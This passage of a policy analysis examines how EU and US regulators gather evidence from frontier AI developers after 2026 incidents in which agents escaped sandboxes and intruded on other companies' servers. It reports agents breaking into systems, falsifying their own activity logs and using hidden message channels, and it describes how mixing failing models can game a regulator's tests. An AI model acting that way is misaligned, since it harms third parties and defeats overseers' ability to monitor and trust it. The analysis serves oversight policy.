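| Request for information (Article 91) | General-purpose models | Compliance documents and other necessary information | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
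| Evaluation (Article 92) | General-purpose models | Access to the model itself | €15 million or 3% | Not separately listed |
| Inspection (Article 75a) | AI systems under the AI Office | Entry to offices, copies of records, answers from staff | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1% |

The simple request is the weakest of these. A company does not have to answer it, but any answer it gives must be correct, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. If the AI Office makes the same request by formal decision, the company must reply, though it can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. Under *Article 75c*, the office can also impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until the company complies.

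Article 91 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, provides for only one kind of information request to model providers, and they must answer it. The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Lawyers may reply on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for anything they leave out.

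*Article 101*, also in the European Commission's text, sets a maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover or €15 million for a model provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to a model. Christoph put the fine for withholding information lower, at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures match the ceiling for false information about AI systems rather than models.

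The difference affects whether a guilty developer would comply. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion holds a document that proves a serious breach. If the maximum fine were 1 percent of turnover (€200 million) for withholding the document and 3 percent (€600 million) for the breach, the developer might well refuse to hand it over and accept the smaller fine. With equal ceilings, it cannot count on that saving, although the Commission may still set a lower fine for a refusal than for a breach it has proved.

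*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to examine the model itself if a developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. In either case, the Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules from July 2026, allows unusually deep access. The Commission can ask for access to the model weights and the servers that run the model, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer stop logging the Commission's sessions, so that the developer cannot study the tests and prepare for them.

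An evaluation can show what a model can do, but little about what OpenAI's staff understood in May. To learn that, the Commission would need to question them, which it can do only in inspections concerning AI systems. During these inspections, its officials can enter premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* described much the same limit on the Commission's powers before legislators amended the Act in 2026. An inspection over ChatGPT might turn up documents about the underlying model, and the Act seems to let the AI Office use them in a case about that model. But officials can enter premises only within the EU, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco.

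Developers can lawfully slow the process in several ways. They can draw out the "structured dialogue" that the AI Office may hold before a request, ask for a longer deadline, object to an outside expert's independence, or argue that a question goes beyond what the Commission needs to assess compliance. Claims of trade secrecy are less useful because, under the procedural rules, they limit who else the Commission may show a document to but don't stop the Commission from getting it. The developer also has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine.

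Waiting for the case to expire is a poor strategy for a developer. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. Delay is more useful to a developer that expects to have replaced the model, or to face a friendlier Commission, by the time the case is ready.

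### The first European requests

An EU official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the summer's incidents before announcing them publicly, as TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* reported. At that point the Commission still depended on the companies to volunteer any further information.

The EU first used its new powers to request information in the week of 24 August, as Virkkunen told reporters in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman confirmed on 26 August that requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's date of 29 August is therefore too late. It may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen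 published that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quoted. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the most exact date, Monday 24 August, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Mätzler also reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman used similar words and would not name the recipients. The wording is confusing because a reply to a simple request is voluntary under Article 75a, whereas Article 91 makes a reply compulsory. The recipients were model providers, so the better reading is that they had to answer. A company that ignored the request could still argue that the title had misled it,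 and the Commission could prevent that argument by changing the title.

As of 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing replies, some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It had also begun looking at the incidents. Virkkunen met the scientific panel on 9 October and spoke of cases of lost control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that test models.

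That month the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their incidents, including whether any had affected organisations in the EU, according to Bloomberg. KultureGeek (2026) reported two requests to each company, so the questions of 6 November were probably the second request. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the summer. It received their replies on 24 November.

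In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The sources expected the Commission to avoid the Act's research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

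Opening proceedings would start the formal process that can lead to a fine, but it would add little to what the European Commission can find out. Under its procedural rules, the Commission can already request information and demand access to models before it opens a case. Neither company is publicly known to have faced such an access demand. In a dispute about how agents escaped, the companies' logs would probably be more useful than their model weights.

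### Subpoenas in the United States

American regulators use investigative subpoenas to demand documents or testimony before any lawsuit. If a company refuses, the regulator has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company risks punishment for contempt if it then disobeys the court. California's Attorney General goes to a state court and the FTC to a federal one. Refusal does not by itself bring the kind of fine that European regulators can impose. Lying to a federal agency is a separate crime.

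Courts set a low bar for enforcing an agency's demand for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the FTC may investigate merely to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant to the inquiry. The California Supreme Court adopted a similar test for the state's Attorney General in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961).

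American law also addresses the circular problem. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), a shoe manufacturer refused to hand over payroll records from some of its plants, arguing that the labour law did not cover those plants. The Supreme Court enforced the subpoena without first deciding whether the law applied. A developer would therefore struggle to withhold records of an internal model just by asserting that no statute covers it. The regulator still has to know enough about the model to describe the records it wants.

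A developer usually gains more by bargaining than by refusing outright. Its lawyers can negotiate over search terms and dates, hand over documents in instalments and argue that a broad demand is too burdensome. A company generally has 20 days to ask the FTC to cancel or narrow a demand. The FTC normally publishes these petitions, which discourages companies that want to keep an investigation quiet from filing them.

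Legal privilege can let a developer conceal information for longer. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees had told the company's lawyers during an internal investigation, but not the underlying facts. If a developer's lawyers investigate an escaped agent, the developer may be able to withhold their interview notes but would still have to produce the logs. Privilege may be narrower in the EU. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), a competition case, the Court of Justice refused to protect advice from a company's in-house lawyers, but it has not yet decided whether the same rule applies under the AI Act.

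California served its subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October, after opening a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September. According to the California Department of Justice, the subpoena contained "additional questions" about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models, so it covered more than the Hugging Face intrusion. The department also invited anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward, and it can compare what they report with OpenAI's answers.

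California sued less than seven weeks later, and its complaint cited the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI had disclosed to the state. The lawsuit also lets California use pre-trial discovery, in which lawyers can question witnesses under oath and a judge settles disputes over documents, but OpenAI can demand documents from the state in return.

The main advantage American authorities have over the European Commission is their power to compel testimony. The Commission can fine a developer without going to court first and can demand a model's weights, but it has no clear power to question the engineers who worked on an unreleased model. California can question those engineers under oath, and many of them work in the state.

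### Testing a model from outside

A regulator without access to a developer's records can still test the model as a customer would, by sending it questions and judging the answers. This method has two weaknesses even if the developer behaves honestly. A bad model may pass by luck, because any test uses a limited number of questions, and the developer knows far better than the regulator how its model is likely to perform.

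Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, turn the developer's knowledge to the regulator's advantage. In their scheme, a developer pays a fee to take the test and earns a licence whose value depends on the result. Let $C$ be the fee and $R$ the value of the licence for a developer that passes. If a model that breaks the rules passes with probability $p_{\text{bad}}$ and one that follows them passes with probability $p_{\text{good}}$, the regulator wants

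$$p_{\text{bad}} \times R \le C < p_{\text{good}} \times R.$$

Suppose the fee is €15 million and the licence is worth €250 million. If at most 6 percent of bad models pass the test, a developer with a bad model can expect at most €15 million from applying, which only covers the fee. A developer whose good model passes 80 percent of the time can expect €200 million. Only the developer with the good model can expect to profit, so the regulator learns something from who applies.

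The researchers tested a version of this on image classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95 percent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The regulator in the experiment wanted to keep out models that did this. As test results accumulated, the licence of the model that relied less on the background rose to its maximum of 250, while the other model never earned back its fee of 15.

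The scheme works only for some rules. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can keep out all the bad models and admit all the good ones only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. Otherwise, a developer can combine two bad models into a service that passes. Formally, the set of failing results must be closed and convex.

For example, suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse at least 85 percent of dangerous requests in each of two areas, hacking and biological weapons. Model A refuses 99 percent of the hacking requests but only 75 percent of the biological ones, and model B does the reverse. Both fail, but if the developer sends each request to A or B at random, the service refuses 87 percent of each kind and passes.

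Singh and colleagues treat the mixed service as evasion because the developer has improved neither model, although the service refuses 87 percent of each kind of request and so arguably obeys the rule as written. From outside, the regulator cannot distinguish the mixture from a single model that refuses 87 percent of both kinds, so it must allow both services or reject both.

This problem affects many of the rules a safety regulator would naturally write. A rule that a model must pass every item on a checklist can be open to mixing, and so can a rule about its worst result across several groups of users. Averages are safe from mixing. If the regulator required an average refusal rate of 90 percent across the two kinds of request, A, B and the mixture would all score 87 percent and fail. But a model that refused every hacking request and only 80 percent of the biological ones would pass. Where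 one kind of failure could kill thousands of people, a regulator may reasonably prefer the checklist and accept some gaming, or weight the gravest risk much more heavily in the average.

None of the frontier statutes sells licences in this way, and the experiments used much simpler models than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude. The method also assumes that a model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. The Commission can switch off a developer's logs, which makes it harder for the developer to learn what the test looks like, but a regulator cannot run outside tests on a model it does not know exists.

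### How much to ask for

A regulator that makes a broad demand does not have to guess where the trouble is, but it may receive more material than it can read. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, a first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If the AI Office's 38 safety staff did nothing else and each read 100 transcripts a day, they would need about eleven years. A developer can exploit this by handing over everything at once. AI models could do much of the reading, as Claude did for Anthropic, but a regulator would want to avoid relying on the model of the company it was investigating.

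A narrow question gets an answer that officials can read, but a developer can often answer it truthfully without revealing much. If California had asked OpenAI only about Hugging Face, the state might never have learned of the other losses of control.

Random samples help with common failures. If a fraction $q$ of test runs broke the rules, a sample of $n$ runs will include at least one of them with probability

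$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If 1 percent of runs go wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But Anthropic initially found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, and a sample of 300 would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them. For events this rare, the regulator has to rely on the developer's own search. Anthropic's first search missed a case, so the regulator should examine how the search was done as closely as what it found.

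A sensible first demand is therefore a list of every model in internal use above a certain size, a list of every test in which an agent reached something it should not have, and an explanation of how the developer found them. Officials can read these in days and then ask for full records of the few worst cases. The lists also ease the circular problem of having to know a model's name before asking about it. If a missing model or incident later comes to light, the Commission can seek a fine for an incomplete answer, which is far easier to prove than carelessness.

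## Getting developers, employees and auditors to disclose

Regulators cannot find rare incidents for themselves, so they depend on people who come forward without a subpoena. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's law has no systematic way of checking compliance, which leaves the state relying on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

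On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the state had learned of the break-ins through the companies' voluntary announcements, not through any reporting duty, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. If regulators punish companies for what they disclose voluntarily, companies may disclose less in the future.

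### When reporting pays

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the standard model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A company has broken a rule and the regulator does not know. Silence costs the company the expected penalty, $p \times S$, while a report costs it a penalty $R$ for certain. It does better by reporting when

$$R \le p \times S.$$

Suppose a developer's models have broken into another company's servers, the chance of detection is 10 percent, and the penalty is $500 million in fines and damages. Staying silent then costs the developer $50 million on average, so it will report only if reporting costs no more than that.

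A 90 percent discount on the fine for developers that report themselves leaves deterrence unchanged if the regulator would catch only one in ten of those that stay silent. With a full fine of $500 million, a developer deciding whether to cut corners expects to lose $50 million whether it would later report or stay silent. The regulator also no longer has to hunt for the companies that come forward. Victims can gain too. The economist Robert Innes pointed out in 1999 that a company that reports early can also limit the damage early. A hacked company, for example, can replace its stolen passwords only once it knows that they are stolen.

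The discount works only if companies that stay silent face a real risk of being caught. If the regulator stopped looking for them, $p$ would fall towards zero, and so would the fine any company would pay to confess. A full amnesty also fails, because although every company would report, none would be penalised for breaking the rule.

Now remove the discount, so that a report exposes the developer to the full $500 million, and add a penalty $F$ for failing to report. Reporting pays only when

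$$S \le p \times (S + F).$$

SB 53 caps the penalty for failing to report at $1 million. If reporting would cost a developer $500 million and silence has a 10 percent chance of being detected, the expected cost of silence is 10 percent of $501 million, or $50.1 million. A developer that considered only money would therefore not report. For silence to cost as much as reporting, the penalty would have to rise to $4.5 billion or the chance of detection to 99.8 percent.

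A single discount for self-reporting cannot suit every incident, because some are much easier to detect than others. If a victim is likely to notice a break-in, the chance of detection might be 90 percent and the expected cost of silence $450 million. Letting the developer confess for $50 million would then save it $400 million when it would probably have been caught anyway. If an agent reaches a forbidden website but does no damage, the chance of detection might be 1 percent, and even a 90 percent discount would be too small to persuade the developer to report it.

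The usual remedy is to reserve the discount for companies that report before a victim or a regulator finds out. Anthropic would probably have qualified under such a rule for at least two of the break-ins it announced in July 2026, because those victims had noticed nothing. OpenAI probably would not have qualified, because it came forward five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

The model also assumes that the company knows what it has done. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) showed that penalties based on a company's own findings can give it a reason not to look. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer "discovers" an incident, a word that a guide for company lawyers on Mondaq lists among the Act's undefined terms. A developer that never searched its logs could argue that the 15 days had never begun. New York's test is whether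 the developer has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. This leaves less room for that argument, though a company that collects few facts still benefits.

### What developers have to report

SB 53 requires only four items in an incident report, according to the section reproduced by Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, which makes filing one less embarrassing. But the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other state agencies, and the Attorney General may also pass them on, so the statute doesn't stop the office that collects reports from sharing them with the office that sues. It also doesn't offer lower penalties to developers that report.

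The penalties for not reporting are also uneven. All frontier developers have to report, but National Law Review describes the $1 million penalty as applying to large ones, so a developer with less than $500 million in revenue would not face it.

Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of internal risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set in writing, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Because the summaries cover catastrophic risk, they need not mention a break-in that injured nobody, and could be complete yet omit most of what happened in 2026.

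Nobody outside the state government knows whether the system has produced any incident reports. When a legislator asked Snow whether any had arrived, he gave no number and said OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported. The office must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027.

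Snow's view of the threshold is open to challenge. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations does not cover the kind OpenAI was running, contrary to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It applies only when a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception the test was not designed to elicit. OpenAI's better argument is that the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a state agency has now in effect agreed.

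The European duty to report serious incidents is broader. Kwon and Casper found that, under the AI Act and its code of practice, it applies throughout a model's life, including before release. Companies that signed the code have 2 to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is 5 days. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's incidents even before it could fine them for not reporting.

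Since August, a model provider that fails to report has risked a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover. If the Commission fined the silence and the underlying breach separately, each at the maximum, $F$ would equal $S$, and reporting would cost no more than silence once the chance of detection reached one in two. That is a much stronger incentive than California's. Under Article 101, which governs these fines, the Commission must consider gravity, duration and any commitments the provider has made, but the article sets no discount for self-reporting. The parallel rule for AI systems lists whether the company itself notified the authorities as a factor in setting fines. Its omission for models is odd, and the Commission could correct it by publishing a leniency policy.

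California is more likely to widen its reporting duty than to add a discount. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts whether critical safety incidents should include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). On 18 November he released their recommendations, which include broader incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

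A broader reporting duty would remove the excuse that an incident fell below the threshold. A developer would still risk far more by reporting than by paying a $1 million penalty, but many firms obey clear rules that they could profitably break. A clear duty also gives a compliance officer grounds to insist on reporting when colleagues would rather wait.

### What other developers learned from 2026

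OpenAI faced subpoenas and a lawsuit within four months of its disclosure. Anthropic also received demands from the FTC and the Commission, although its victims might never have known without its disclosure. A lawyer at a company that had disclosed less could reasonably conclude that disclosure prompts investigations. KQED noted in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not show that they had had no incidents.

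There is a decent case for the opposite prediction. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, in The Next Web, reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed break-ins within days of OpenAI. Investigations were already easy to foresee by then. Silence has also become riskier. Mission Local cites a Reuters report tying OpenAI to a May incident, which it had not disclosed, where agents hijacked a German website. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development. Some of them presumably know about incidents, and every such source raises $p$.

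Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security. OpenAI may have sincerely changed its mind, but a company that has already borne the burden of disclosure would also want its rivals to bear it.

These disclosures came before the lawsuit and the subpoenas, so they cannot show how developers respond to being punished. Other industries have a longer record of such responses.

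In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous clearance. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain in the same way. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975 and transferred it to NASA a year later, because pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

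Airlines have a separate programme, in which the FAA forgoes a fine if the company discloses an unintentional violation before the agency learns of it and then fixes the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed fuselage inspections on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them with passengers, and a friendly FAA supervisor did nothing to stop it. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. A regulator that offers leniency therefore has to check that the violation has stopped.

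The best figures come from price-fixing. Until 1993 the US Justice Department decided case by case whether to grant leniency to a cartel member that confessed, and it received about one application a year. It then made immunity from prosecution automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, and applications rose to more than one a month. Nathan Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), examined cartel cases from 1985 to 2005. Cartel discoveries jumped after the change and then fell below their old level, as expected if leniency first exposes existing cartels and then discourages new ones. He estimated that the detection rate rose by about 60 percent and that cartel formation fell by a similar proportion.

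A developer would respond less strongly to leniency than a cartel member does, because it has no accomplices. Cartel members confess partly out of fear that another member will confess first, and OpenAI had no partner in the intrusion who could report it. The aviation schemes are closer to a developer's situation in this respect, and they suggest that people will report near misses in great numbers to a body that cannot punish them.

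The events of 2026 will most likely lead developers to keep announcing the break-ins that outsiders would discover anyway and to become more guarded about the rest. That would be a bad outcome. OpenAI's warning signs in May were near misses like the United crew's, and another developer might have learned from them. California could get more such reports by forbidding the Attorney General to use a promptly filed report of a harmless incident as evidence against the company that filed it. The state would still be free to prove the same facts from logs.

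### Employees who come forward

An employee who might report a violation can give a developer the same reason to confess that an accomplice would. If the developer in the earlier example thinks that staff tips raise the chance of detection from 10 to 40 percent, its expected penalty for staying silent rises from $50 million to $200 million. The regulator can then set the penalty for a developer that confesses four times as high and still get a confession.

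SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the Mondaq guide, once an employee in a retaliation suit has shown a violation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. Courts can award attorneys' fees, which can help employees who have lost their salary afford to sue.

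The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training software and sees an agent using a hidden message channel may not be covered. A safety researcher may also be unprotected when reporting a break-in that neither endangers anyone's life nor involves a breach of the Act. California's general whistleblower statute protects such people only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken some law, which is hard to judge when officials say the conduct was not even reportable. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's act as it stood in January 2026.

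The AI Office has a better channel for anyone afraid of being identified. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes a secure inbox where engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report anonymously in any EU language, follow the case and answer questions. Follow-up questions matter because a first tip about an AI incident will seldom specify which logs to request. The office's two complaint forms, one for the public and one for businesses that build on a model, require identification. Anonymity has limits in a small field, however, because if only six people knew about an unreleased prototype, their employer can probably work out who talked.

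Neither California nor the EU pays for tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive a similar share. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 41 percent of the cases to light in health care, where rewards are available because the government is a big customer, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Employees might want payment because disclosure can harm their careers. In 82 percent of the study's cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing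 responsibilities.

A reward tied to SB 53's penalties would be too small. Thirty percent of a $1 million penalty is $300,000, which would not compensate a senior researcher for losing shares in a frontier developer. A tenth of a €600 million European fine would be €60 million, which would be enough. Rewards that large also encourage weak tips and give employees a reason to let a problem grow before reporting it. The SEC deals with part of this by letting employees report internally first. If they go to the SEC within 120 days, it treats them as having reported on the date of their internal report.

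### Auditors chosen by the company they audit

Employees know what happened but risk their careers by saying so. Outside auditors have less to lose, but the risk of losing a client can still deter them from disclosing problems. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate. Mission Local reports that the investigation covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report was more than OpenAI had to provide, but a regulator building a case about carelessness would have wanted answers to the questions the company excluded.

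California dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law, and the state can remove auditors that break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take on a client in which they have an interest that would impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports for ten years, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, and may not staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for its subject at the client within the past year.

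The other law, SB 813, creates a higher, optional grade called an independent verification organisation, for auditors that show the state they have expertise in AI risk. Newsom's September order brought preparations for both laws forward into 2027. Audits remain voluntary for frontier developers, but a separate law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The experts who reported to Newsom in November want independent testing to be compulsory for AI companies, from training to release.

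In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, in the words Mondaq quotes. Under an earlier version of the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. This would have given developers a strong incentive to seek the most lenient certifier.

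Under the final wording, an audit can hurt a developer as well as help it. AB 1405 requires the audit report to list deficiencies and what the company should do about them. A developer that fixed everything can show the report to a jury, but if it left a serious gap open for six months, the report is strong evidence for the other side. As with self-reporting, a developer that suspects an audit would go badly can decide not to have one. A regulator could reasonably ask every large developer for its latest audit and draw inferences about those that have none.

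Neither law stops the developer from choosing and paying its auditor. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they have to be careful because they want to be let back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared this to the years before the 2008 crash, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

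Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested almost exactly that reform in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. The state licensed the auditors and could bar them for misreporting. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules for two years, while the other 240 hired auditors as before.

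Under the new rules, a factory could not pick its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 percent. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was actually in breach. The same audit firms reported more honestly at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. Pollution from the factories under the new rules then fell by 28 percent relative to the others, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

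That is strong evidence that licensing and the threat of removal, roughly what AB 1405 provides, do not make auditors honest while the client chooses and pays them. It does not show which part of the reform worked, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were all introduced at the same time.

Copying the scheme for AI would be cheap, with only about five large developers to audit, but choosing auditors and checking their work would be harder than in Gujarat. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a random draw might choose among only a handful, some with staff who used to work at the developer. Checking is easier for chimney emissions, because an engineer can measure them again and compare the two readings. A second team could rerun a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but it would have no such measurement of whether a developer's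 containment was good enough. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. California could start by assigning and paying auditors for the parts of an audit that a second team can repeat.

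## Choosing the legal claim and proving it

By the end of November 2026, ten American states had sued OpenAI. Florida filed on 1 June, eight more states on 14 October and California on 16 November. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law in any of these cases. All ten rely mainly on consumer protection law and tort (the law of civil wrongs), both much older than AI. A regulator's choice of claim determines which facts it has to prove, and a developer can withhold some facts more easily than others.

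### Breaking a published safety framework

The simplest claim is that a developer broke its own promise. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General has to show that the company is a large frontier developer and that it did not keep a commitment in its safety framework. He does not have to show harm or intent to break the law. The statute also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

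The first public accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that this rating triggers special safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards.

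OpenAI said it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods), which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that he did not find the documents ambiguous.

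A court can settle what the framework means by reading it. Whether the model had long-range autonomy is harder to settle, because OpenAI says it has no definitive test for this and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. To investigate further, a regulator would need the test results and the experts' notes, and it might then find only a debatable judgement made in good faith.

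The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced any action over the release since then. The office may have found OpenAI's reading persuasive, or it may not have wanted to test a new statute in a case that depended on an unclear sentence.

Under this kind of claim, a developer can reduce its expected penalty by making vague promises. Suppose a developer skips a safeguard and the Attorney General sues for the maximum of $1 million. He might have a 90 percent chance of winning if the framework promises the safeguard for "every model rated high", but only a 20 percent chance if it promises "appropriate safeguards where warranted". The vaguer wording would reduce the developer's expected loss for the same conduct from $900,000 to $200,000.

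SB 53 limits the problem a little. It lists subjects that every framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, so an empty framework would itself break the law. But a developer may change its framework at any time, and can lawfully remove an inconvenient promise before a release, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the duty as little more than choosing a safety plan and being honest about it.

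Courts have no settled way of reading these documents. In contract disputes they often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would favour the regulator, but when the state seeks a penalty they often give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. A regulator could avoid depending on either approach by asking developers, before the next release, what their unclear clauses mean. OpenAI published its clarification alongside the finished model, when it already knew how the model had scored.

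### Deception and unfair practices

Consumer protection law lets a regulator compare what a company tells the public with what it does. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) sets out Florida's tests for deception and unfairness. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and no benefit outweighs that injury. Florida can collect civil penalties only for wilful violations, but a company acts wilfully if it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

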